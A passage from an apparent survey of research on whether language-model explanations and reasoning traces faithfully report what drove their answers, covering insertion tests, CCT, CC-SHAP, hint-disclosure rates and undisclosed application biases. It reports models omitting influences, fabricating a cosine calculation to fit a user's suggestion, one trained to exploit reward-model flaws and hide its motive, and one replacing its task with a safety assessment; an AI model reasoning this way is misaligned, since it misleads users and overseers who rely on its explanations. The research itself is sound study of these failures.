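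2. A second model, which has learned to work backwards from a premise and an explanation, writes a hypothesis that might provoke one of these statements.
3. The original model labels and explains the new hypothesis.
4. The program checks whether the new explanation matches one of the contradictory statements word for word.

In the snowboarder example, the search produced the hypothesis "The guy is outside." The model labelled it a contradiction and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

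The search started from 9,824 test pairs and found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. The researchers read 100 of them and judged the new hypothesis realistic in 82, which suggests about 443 genuine cases, a success rate of about 4.5%. The model probably contradicts itself more often than that, because the search missed contradictions worded differently from those it looked for. Still, when the researchers looked for contradictions by hand, they found none in three attempts.

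A contradiction shows that at least one of the explanations is unfaithful or that the model decided badly at least once, but it doesn't show which. Suppose a model says a picture contains a dog when asked about animals, but says it contains no dog when asked about huskies. It may have detected the dog only the first time, in which case both explanations are faithful. A bad decision also seems more likely than an unfaithful explanation in the snowboarding case, because that model predicts its label from the explanation, so the false claim about snowboarding probably did lead to the wrong label.

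Consistency proves even less. A bank's model that blamed every refusal on income would never contradict itself, even if it decided by postcode.

### Are the answer and the explanation connected?

A network trained to produce both labels and explanations could learn the two tasks separately, leaving its explanations unrelated to its labels. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests for this and applied them to T5 models trained on e-SNLI and CoS-E.

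First, they added gradually increasing random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. The labels and the explanations broke down at about the same level of noise. If they had broken down at different levels, they would probably have depended on different processes. For example, when asked what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, the model kept answering "have fun" and giving a sensible reason at lower noise levels. With more noise, it gave no valid answer and explained that "a hamburger is a hamburger".

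The second test identifies the input words that the label is most sensitive to. The researchers hid the top 10%, 20% or 30% of these words and retrained the model. This made its explanations worse than hiding random words did. Hiding the words that mattered most for the explanation also made the labels less accurate.

Wiegreffe and colleagues present these links as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Enough noise would disrupt even two unrelated systems that read the same text. The second test can also miss a shortcut. If a model answers "contradiction" only because it sees the word "sleeping", then explains that nobody can sleep while riding a bike, the word matters for both outputs. The model passes even though its explanation doesn't give the real reason.

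### Inserting a word

A more direct test is to create a cause and see whether the explanation mentions it. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) did this by inserting words into the input. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral", explaining that not all men are tall. When the hypothesis was changed to "A tall person in a blue suit", the answer became "contradiction". This is reasonable, since the suit is black, but the new explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

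The test inserts words at four positions in each input, with several candidate insertions at each position. Some candidates come from a model trained to suggest text that fits a different label, and others are random adjectives and adverbs. If an insertion changes the answer and none of the inserted words appears in the new explanation, that explanation counts as unfaithful. The table shows the results for four T5-based models on e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE, a task in which the model picks the sentence that violates common sense.

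| Dataset | Inputs where an insertion changed the answer | Share of those with an unfaithful explanation | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

These percentages count inputs for which the search found at least one explanation that failed the test, so a longer search would produce higher figures. They don't estimate how often the models' ordinary explanations are unfaithful. An insertion might also work indirectly, by making the model rely on some other part of the input. Atanasova and colleagues assumed this is rare but did not test it.

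The models may also have left out some words just because they were unusual. On e-SNLI, explanations omitted 54–60% of the random words that changed an answer, compared with 41–53% of the insertions chosen by the trained model. Atanasova and colleagues suspect this is because the random words were rarer in the dataset. Synonyms probably did little to inflate the omission counts, since no explanation paraphrased the insertion in 800 cases checked by hand.

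### Rebuilding the input from the reasons

The second test from Atanasova and colleagues builds a new input from only the reasons stated in the explanation. If those reasons were enough to produce the original answer, the new input should produce the same answer.

In one e-SNLI pair, the premise is that many people are standing outside a building and talking, and the hypothesis is that they are having a chat before going into the work building. The model answered "neutral" and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The explanation follows a common template, so a program can turn it into a new pair with the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat". The model answered "entailment" for the new pair, so the stated reason was not enough for "neutral". Perhaps the original answer depended on the work building, which the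 premise doesn't mention.

The program could rebuild only 39–45% of the e-SNLI inputs, because the other explanations didn't contain two usable sentences. Between 7.7% and 9.7% of all e-SNLI explanations failed the test, or roughly a fifth of those that could be tested. The paper's text gives a maximum of 14%, which doesn't match its table. On ComVE, where the explanation replaces the sensible sentence, 23–40% failed. The researchers found no way to rebuild CoS-E inputs.

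A short explanation can fail this test because it leaves out what the listener already knows, even if everything in it is true of the model.

Atanasova and colleagues also compared designs that used one model or two, and explanations written with or without a given label. No design consistently produced the most faithful explanations. This suggests that separating the explanation from the prediction, as in explain-then-predict, is not enough to make explanations faithful.

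### Explanations that mention everything

A model can get a perfect score on the insertion test by copying its whole input into the explanation. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points this out and argues that a useful explanation must also leave out what didn't matter. It proposes measuring whether explanations mention influential words more often than uninfluential ones.

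They also objected to counting only changed answers. An insertion that raises the probability of a label from 49% to 51% may change the answer, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% may not, although its effect is much larger. Their measure, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), uses the total shift in the probabilities. If $P$ and $Q$ are the model's probabilities before and after the insertion, the shift is

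$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{y} |P(y) - Q(y)|,$$

which runs from 0 to 1. CCT is the correlation between this shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word.

The correction reversed the result for Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B. By the original test, its explanations were more faithful on ECQA, where they omitted 24.1% of the influential insertions, than on e-SNLI, where they omitted 29.3%. But the CCT score was 0.083 on ECQA and 0.411 on e-SNLI. The ECQA explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most insertions whether or not these had affected the model's answer.

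CCT needs the model's probabilities, which companies don't always release. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, therefore introduced a simpler version called Phi-CCT. Let $I$ be 1 if the insertion changes the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let $M$ be 1 if the new explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{Phi-CCT} = \operatorname{corr}(I, M).$$

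A score of 1 means that the explanations mention exactly the words that changed the answer, and 0 means that mentions reveal nothing about influence. Suppose researchers insert 200 words, of which 100 change the answer:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| 100 influential words | 60 | 40 |
| 100 other words | 10 | 90 |

For a table with four cells, the correlation is the difference between the products of the diagonals, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

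$$\frac{60 \times 90 - 40 \times 10}{\sqrt{100 \times 100 \times 70 \times 130}} \approx 0.52.$$

The insertion test would use only the first row, giving a score of 60%. A model that mentioned all 200 words would score 100% on that test but earn no credit on Phi-CCT. Across 75 models and many ways of prompting them, Phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT, compared with 9% for the original insertion test.

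Phi-CCT has its own weakness because random insertions rarely change an answer. On ComVE, only 1.4% of them changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B, an openly available model. If influential words were that rare in the example above, with the same 60% and 10% mention rates, the score would drop from 0.52 to about 0.19, because nearly all the mentioned words would be uninfluential. The measure therefore favours short explanations when influence is rare, and scores from different datasets are hard to compare.

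Siegel and colleagues propose F-AUROC as a remedy. They ask the model for explanations of five lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot how often explanations of each length mention influential words against how often they mention other words. The area under the curve is 0.5 if the mentions carry no information about which words were influential, and 1 if they identify those words perfectly. With a single length and the rates in the example, the area would be 0.75 however rare the influential words were.

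Rare changes distort the insertion test in another way if researchers calculate the score over all inputs. Suppose an edit changes 14 answers out of 1,000 and the explanations never mention it. The model still scores 98.6%, even though its explanations failed in all 14 cases. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) discusses this problem for models that answer questions about pictures. It recommends also reporting how often explanations mention the edit when the answer changes, and correlating mentions with the size of the shift.

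None of these scores shows whether an explanation uses a word sensibly. "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny" counts as mentioning "joyous", and so would a nonsensical sentence containing the word. A model could also score fairly well by mentioning only adjectives and adverbs, since those are the words researchers insert.

### Comparing what each output depends on

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, proposed CC-SHAP, which tests whether the same input words matter for the answer and for the explanation, without editing the input to change the answer. It is much like the second test by Wiegreffe and colleagues, but it gives each explanation its own score.

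The method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. To find how much an input word contributes to an answer, a program hides various combinations of the other input words and records how much the answer's probability changes when it adds the word. The average change is the word's contribution. The number of combinations doubles with every extra word, so the program tries only a random sample. It then measures the input word's contribution to each word of the explanation in the same way and averages the results.

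After scaling, each input word $j$ has a contribution $a_j$ to the answer and $b_j$ to the explanation. CC-SHAP measures how similar the two patterns are:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j b_j^2}}.$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the words "sleeping", "riding" and "bike" contribute 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the answer, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to the explanation. The score is about 0.80, which is high given that the answer depends mostly on one suspicious word while the explanation draws on all three. CC-SHAP measures which words matter, but not what the explanation says about them.

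Its main advantages are that it works for explanations written before or after the answer and doesn't require anyone to judge whether an explanation mentions something. It took about four minutes per example. On e-SNLI, the 11 models that Parcalabescu and Frank tested scored between −0.11 and 0.18 for explanations written after the answer, so the two patterns had little in common.

### Do the tests look inside the model?

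Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another or with its inputs. A faithful model should be self-consistent, but an unfaithful one can be too. For example, separate parts of the network might produce the answer and the explanation, with both happening to respond to the same words.

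Claude 3.5 Haiku falsely said that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one. Changing a digit and checking whether the explanation mentions it would not expose the false description, because carrying the one and using a lookup table both depend on all four digits.

Cheah and colleagues accept that they cannot observe the computation directly, so they use influence as a proxy for it. If two inputs differ only by the inserted word, then that word caused any change in the answer, whatever happened inside the network. This reasoning works well when a model fails the test, because an explanation that omits the word has left out a demonstrated cause. It is much weaker when a model passes, because an explanation can name the right word and still give a false account of how the model used it.

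A loan applicant may only need to know which facts made the difference, but an engineer repairing the network would also want to know how it combined them.

### Chance, wording and strange sentences

Herrewijnen and colleagues raise three practical objections to tests that rely on edited inputs.

If a model can answer the same question differently on two runs, a changed answer may be due to chance rather than the edit. Parcalabescu and Frank repeated their tests three times on seven models and found that the results of existing tests varied a lot because each run produced different explanations, while CC-SHAP was much more stable. Siegel and colleagues avoid most of this variation by making the model always choose its most probable next word, but this tests only one of the explanations that a user might receive. Researchers could also rerun the unedited input many times to learn how often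 the answer changes by chance.

Models are also sensitive to small changes in wording. If removing a comma can change an answer, inserting "joyous" might change it for reasons unrelated to the word's meaning. The edit would still be the cause, and an explanation that presented the answer as the result of careful reasoning would still mislead. But the failure would be evidence of an unstable model more than of a concealed reason.

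The wording of the request for an explanation also matters, and researchers can measure its effect by varying it. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) gave models only one of two inputs, such as a picture without its text, and asked what they would answer if they had both. The original request included a remark that repeating the current answer was to be expected if the missing input would add nothing. Without this remark, models predicted that a median of 32.0% of their answers would change on one dataset, up from 10.3%. But across four alternative wordings and two models, answers changed more often than predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons and less often in only four. The wording therefore affected the size of the error much more than its direction.

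The third objection is that edited inputs are often unnatural. A model may refuse to answer a strange question, or respond to a hidden pattern in text that another model wrote. In 2024, Siegel and colleagues had a language model rate how natural the edited sentences were and kept the top 20%. A year later, they found that many of the top 20% were still very odd, and kept only the top 5%. Even natural edits can have baffling effects. In one example, a man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. Calling the building "greyish" moved Qwen 2.5 72B from 99.8% "neutral" to 93.8% "entailment", but the explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

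*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares real records instead of inventing edits. It takes a record from a dataset and looks for others that differ from it in only a few features. These records are natural, but if two of them differ in three features, nobody can tell which of the three changed the answer. Such comparisons are better suited to checking whether an explanation helps an observer predict other answers.

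A model that ignores its input may still classify a review as positive after researchers delete every positive word. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that this unchanged result can expose an unfaithful explanation. If the explanation cites certain words and removing them doesn't change the classification, the model probably didn't need them.

### Do the tests agree?

Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests on the same 11 models, using 100 examples from each of five tasks. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on e-SNLI, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% on a test that plants a suggested answer in the prompt to 65% on the insertion test. Some disagreement between the tests is reasonable because several measure whether the answer depends on a reasoning trace.

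The verdict on a model's explanations can depend arbitrarily on the choice of test. On e-SNLI, GPT-2 scored 100% on two tests of its reasoning traces and 0% on three others. Its answers hardly ever changed, whatever the researchers did, and an unchanged answer counts as a pass when the test plants a suggestion but as a failure when it damages the trace.

A model can also improve on one measure while getting worse on another. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, compressed models by storing their parameters less precisely. After one kind of compression, the share of Qwen2.5-14B's explanations that passed the planted-suggestion test on e-SNLI fell from 90.0% to 41.8%, while its CC-SHAP score rose from 0.819 to 0.895. The same happened on a set of health claims. Most of the compressed models changed far less.

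Dhaini and colleagues compared two other measures of faithfulness and found that they classified about half of the explanations differently. The first tests whether the model adopts a different answer when it is shown, in a new session, a version of the explanation rewritten to support that answer. The second averages a similar test with two more, such as whether the model notices when important words are missing from the input. The figure of one half is hard to interpret because the researchers counted only the top quarter of scores on the averaged measure as faithful. If the rewriting test passed three quarters of the explanations, the two measures would have to disagree on at least half, even if they ranked every explanation in the same order. The rewriting test is also a doubtful measure of faithfulness, since it shows that a text can persuade the model, not that the original explanation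 described the model's decision.

The tests don't settle whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. Siegel and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models did, within each family of models and on every measure they used. Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend among models of 7 to 40 billion parameters, but they tested so few sizes, with only 100 examples per task, that they could easily have missed one.

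## How often do language models leave out what influenced them, and why?

Besides inserting words, researchers can create a known cause by putting a hint about the answer in the prompt. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used hints such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or solved examples whose answers followed a pattern. According to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the models' answers in that study followed the hint, but their reasoning traces did not mention it and justified the answers in other ways.

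Two years later, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and gave them to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's mentioned it, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace may still omit what influenced the answer.

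### Rates by model and hint

Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 openly available models. Each model answered 498 questions with and without a hint, and every hint pointed to a wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace relied on the hint. By this standard, the models disclosed 69.7% of influential hints, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size was almost unrelated to its disclosure rate.

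The kind of hint made a large difference. The table also shows results from a second method, which first searched each trace for telltale phrases, then used other models to judge only the traces that contained none.

| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to the phrase search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
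| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap in the professor's row comes mostly from a difference in definition. Nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but only about half used the professor's opinion as a reason. Zaman and Srivastava warn that word searches can mislead, because a model may mention a hint only when checking its answer at the end.

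In some of the apparent omissions, the model may have switched answers by chance. Only 186 switches occurred under the sixth hint, which moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and some of those were probably due to chance. If chance alone produced 186 switches under the "earlier conversation" hint, it would account for more than a quarter of the 650 cases in that row, and an accurate trace would not give the hint as the reason for those switches.

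DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of hints in this study, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judges applied different standards. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the model, the hints and the judge. Cornish and Rogers, whom Young cites, found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

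Users often read only the final answer, which discloses much less than the reasoning trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers influenced by hints. Only the trace mentioned the hint in 55.4% of cases, both the trace and the answer did in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, Young found words related to the hint in 93.0% of traces and in none of the answers. Young calls this suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one option, and a short answer leaves little room for reasons.

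### Newer models and subtler cues

A hint that names the answer is easy to spot, but in practice an assistant model might learn what its user thinks by reading their email. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether 15 open models disclose that they have adapted an answer to such information. The models include recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

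In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the prompt includes information about the user's politics. This information appears either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as an email search. It is either an explicit summary or raw material, such as browsing history, from which the model must infer the user's preference. The trace counts as disclosure only if it states the decision to tailor the answer, not if it merely mentions the user's views.

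Let $F$ be the share of answers that match the preference and $D$ the share of those whose traces disclose the tailoring. The share of undisclosed cases is then

$$U = F(1 - D).$$

If half the answers match the preference and 40% of those include a disclosure, $U$ is $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. The average of $F$ over the models was between 43% and 58% in each condition.

All 15 models disclosed less when the preference came through a tool than when it came in a user message, and less when they had to infer it. Undisclosed cases were 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tools. The models could read the cues, since the 11 that Gema and colleagues tested on this identified the preferred side more than 80% of the time.

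The absolute rates are harder to interpret. Each topic has only two sides, so some answers will match the user's preference by coincidence, and in those cases there is no tailoring to disclose. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue. Coincidences could still inflate $U$, especially when the cue had little effect.

Asking for disclosure did not reliably help. Instructing models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because undisclosed cases became more common with user messages. Telling the models that a system would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points.

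### Omissions without planted cues

All these experiments supply the cue themselves. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that nobody had chosen in advance. They gave seven models job, loan and university applications to accept or reject, and automated the search:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes factors that might affect decisions.
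2. For each factor, a model writes two versions of an application, one that emphasises the factor and one that reduces or removes it.
3. The tested model decides on both versions, with a reasoning trace for each.
4. A statistical test checks whether the factor shifts decisions in one direction.
5. The program discards the factor if the traces cite it as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

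The remaining factors influence decisions but mostly go unmentioned. Five of the seven models favoured women in hiring, by about three to five percentage points. Two Gemma models approved more loans when the application had a formal tone or suggested good English. Every undisclosed gender effect favoured women, and every undisclosed effect of race or ethnicity favoured minority applicants. "Bias" here means a consistent shift, whether or not it is unfair. About a third of the effects have confidence intervals that include zero, so individual results are less certain than the overall pattern.

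In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 decided on two loan applications that were identical except for one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, reasoning that good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither reasoning trace cited religion. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its traces cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

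That last figure probably makes it look as if the model left out religion's influence more often than it did. The size of the effect and its reported significance imply roughly 350 changed decisions, of which about 220 favoured the minority religion and 130 went the other way. Many of these changes probably happened by chance, and in those cases a trace that didn't cite religion was accurate. The test gives good evidence that religion influenced decisions overall, but it cannot show which applicants were affected.

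*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* used pairs of ordinary questions that cannot have the same answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered "no" when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it still answered "no" 63% of the time, once arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The model seems to have started with a tendency to answer "no" and produced arguments to fit it. Measurements inside models support this, because they partly revealed such a tendency before the reasoning began.

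The researchers counted a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the difference matched a general tilt towards "yes" or "no". Of 4,834 pairs, 13.49% met this strict standard for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out the cause in about 75% of cases in Chen and colleagues' study and 0.04% in another. Chen and colleagues counted only answers that a hint had changed, so their figure estimates how likely the model is to leave out a planted influence. The other study counted all pairs, most of which showed no sign of any hidden influence, so its figure estimates how often one particular hidden influence appears in ordinary use.

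Hidden influences can also be too odd for anyone to think of planting. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to find surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations and edit the prompts until the behaviour changed. Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts. The original names had misled the model, although they don't affect what the function does. The agent also studied models that reason before answering, and the cause of many behaviours was hard to predict even from the reasoning trace.

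### Does the answer depend on the trace?

A reasoning trace can help produce the answer even if it leaves out a cause, but it can also have no influence if the answer was effectively fixed before the model wrote the trace. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested for the second possibility by changing the traces of a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight multiple-choice tasks.

In one test, researchers cut the trace short and asked for an answer. In another, they put a mistake into one step and let the model continue. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options. It then chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so its answer clearly depended on the trace.

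The table shows results for five of the tasks. The last two columns show how much the answers changed after cutting the trace or adding mistakes to it, where 0 means they never changed.

| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Effect of cutting | Effect of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
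| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Having a full trace rather than none changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on easy science questions. The trace can also affect answers without improving them, as it did on the logic questions.

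Two further tests checked whether the trace improved accuracy in ways a reader could not see. Replacing the trace with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so the model was not simply benefiting from extra computation while it wrote. Paraphrasing the trace hardly changed accuracy, which suggests that the wording did not carry hidden information.

Larger models relied less on their reasoning traces. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's, probably because the larger model could already answer many of the questions without it. On addition problems, models also relied less on their traces as the sums got easier.

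These models are old, but later work has found similar behaviour. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a study by Boppana and colleagues in which models often kept writing their reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. It also cites evidence that reasoning traces tend to be more faithful when a model needs them to do the task. Recent models can solve more hard problems without visible reasoning, so they probably need their traces less often.

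Dependence and faithfulness are still separate properties, and *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that they tend to fail on different questions. Traces mostly failed to change the answer when the model already leaned strongly towards one, whereas unfaithfulness on its own was more common when the model leaned only weakly.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a reasoning trace that the model used to reach its answer but that hid the user's influence. The user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of a large number and multiply it by five, and suggested that the result was 4. The model could not calculate the cosine, so it divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine. The fuller account in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that changing the suggestion changed the trace to match.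 The model did use the 0.8 in its next step, so a test that altered this number might well have shown that the answer depended on the trace, without revealing where the number came from.

### Why do models leave things out?

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why language models leave out what influenced them. Models may have no access to the process that produced their answers, their training may reward explanations that people like to read, or they may imitate how people justify themselves.

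Herrewijnen and colleagues argue for a lack of access. They follow Sarkar, who holds that a model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, without information about how it reached its answer. The clearest example is Claude 3.5 Haiku's false claim that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one. Inside the network, one path estimated that the sum was near 92, while another worked out that it ended in 5. The researchers traced the calculation again in the conversation where they asked for the explanation and found the same two paths, so the model had not switched to the schoolbook method. (Their tools capture only part of the computation, however.)

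Lack of access is a weaker explanation for an omission when the cause is a sentence in the prompt, because the model can read that sentence. The model may still not detect that a hint influenced it, since that would require some indication of what it would have answered without the hint. But lack of access doesn't explain why a final answer leaves out a hint that the reasoning trace relies on, because the model can read the trace as it writes the answer.

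Training can teach a model to conceal its reasons. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during training, and penalised it for mentioning those flaws. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, the model then hid its motive when asked, although a feature representing the flaws was active in all 100 test conversations. The developers intended to produce this concealment, so the experiment shows only that training can cause it.

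Less deliberate training may have a similar effect. Young reports that Chen and colleagues rewarded a model in a way that made it use hints more, but it mentioned them in fewer than 2% of traces. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a related problem, in which models silently depart from the task, and attributes it to alignment training, which is meant to make models safe and helpful. When GPT-4o did this, its traces typically discussed the structure of the documents and never mentioned the departure. Claude Sonnet's traces looked responsible, but the model had replaced the task with a safety assessment. DeepSeek-V3's traces were faithful 81.3% of the time. Training could explain these differences, but the models differ in many other ways too.

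The evidence is mostly against the idea that models mainly learned to hide what people dislike. If they had, they should disclose embarrassing influences least often. In Young's study, they disclosed hints from unauthorised access most often. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, highly misleading explanations of income predictions were about 1.4 times as common when two people differed in education as when they did not, but differences in sex, race or age had no such effect. The researchers concluded that models mostly have trouble putting their reasoning into words.

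Comparisons between models also suggest that training to please people is not the whole cause. On the paired yes-or-no questions, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found more unfaithfulness in Llama 3.1 70B, which was trained only to predict text (3.25%), than in Llama 3.3 70B, which was also trained to follow instructions (2.09%). Training to reason does not seem to make models disclose more of what influenced them, either. Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of undisclosed influences on loan decisions in the reasoning model QwQ-32B as in a related model without such training.

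Anthropic suggests that the mismatch in the addition case comes from imitation. A model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote. But it learns to do arithmetic internally without such guidance and develops its own methods, so nothing in this process makes its explanations match them.

People's explanations of their own choices are not always good examples for a language model to imitate. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none gave its position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using common beliefs about causes, so an onlooker would give much the same reasons. A language model that learned from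 such explanations would also learn to give plausible reasons for a decision, regardless of what had caused it.

But imitation does not explain why models disclose such different things, since they have all learned from human text. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, and GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. Later training probably accounts for much of this gap. It may therefore determine how much a model discloses about the influences it can detect, while a lack of access limits what it can detect and imitation leads it to give familiar reasons for the rest.

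### Evidence of limited self-knowledge

Some other results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models have no access to what influences their answers. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict features of its own responses to hypothetical prompts, then trained a second model to predict the first from records of its behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better, which suggests it used information those records did not contain. This advantage appeared on simple tasks and disappeared on more complex ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also found that a model's own explanations help observers predict its answers more than other models' explanations do.

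Lindsey tested for self-knowledge more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by inserting the pattern of activity for a concept into Claude models and asking whether they detected anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept only about a fifth of the time, but it almost never reported one when there was none. It could not have worked this out from the prompt, because the change was only in the network. However, recognising a strong artificial signal is easier than working out which of many ordinary influences decided an answer. A bank's model would need to identify the deciding influence to tell an applicant that the postcode was the reason for a refusal.

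## Do explanations help an observer predict what the model will do?

An explanation that leaves out some influences may still help people predict a model's answers. Simulatability is how well an observer (a person or another model) can predict those answers after reading the explanation. Unlike a plausibility rating, a prediction can be checked against the model's actual answer.

### When the explanation gives the answer away

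A simple test is to show the observer a question and the explanation, hide the model's answer, and count correct guesses. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the observer may be able to guess the answer from the question alone, or the explanation may give it away. With a T5 model as the observer, about 85% of the human-written explanations in CoS-E and nearly all of those in e-SNLI gave away the answer.

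Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault, since a good explanation usually reveals the answer. They wanted to know whether an explanation does anything more. Their method puts explanations that give away the answer in one group and the others in a second group. Within each group, it subtracts the observer's accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with it. The score is the plain average of the two gains:

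$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(G_{\text{leaking}} + G_{\text{non-leaking}}).$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and 80 of its explanations leak:

| | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 leaking explanations | 60 (75%) | 80 (100%) | 25 points |
| 20 non-leaking explanations | 15 (75%) | 14 (70%) | −5 points |

Overall, the observer's accuracy rises from 75% to 94%, a gain of 19 points. The adjusted score is only 10, because the explanations that don't give away the answer slightly mislead the observer.

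The adjustment made a large difference. The observer correctly predicted 93.7% of one T5 model's e-SNLI labels, but that model's explanations scored −15.8 after the adjustment. Human explanations scored 4.3 on e-SNLI and 14.7 on CoS-E, and the best model's scored 6.7 and 10.3, too close to the human scores to tell apart. Crowdworkers' ratings did not track the adjusted score, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

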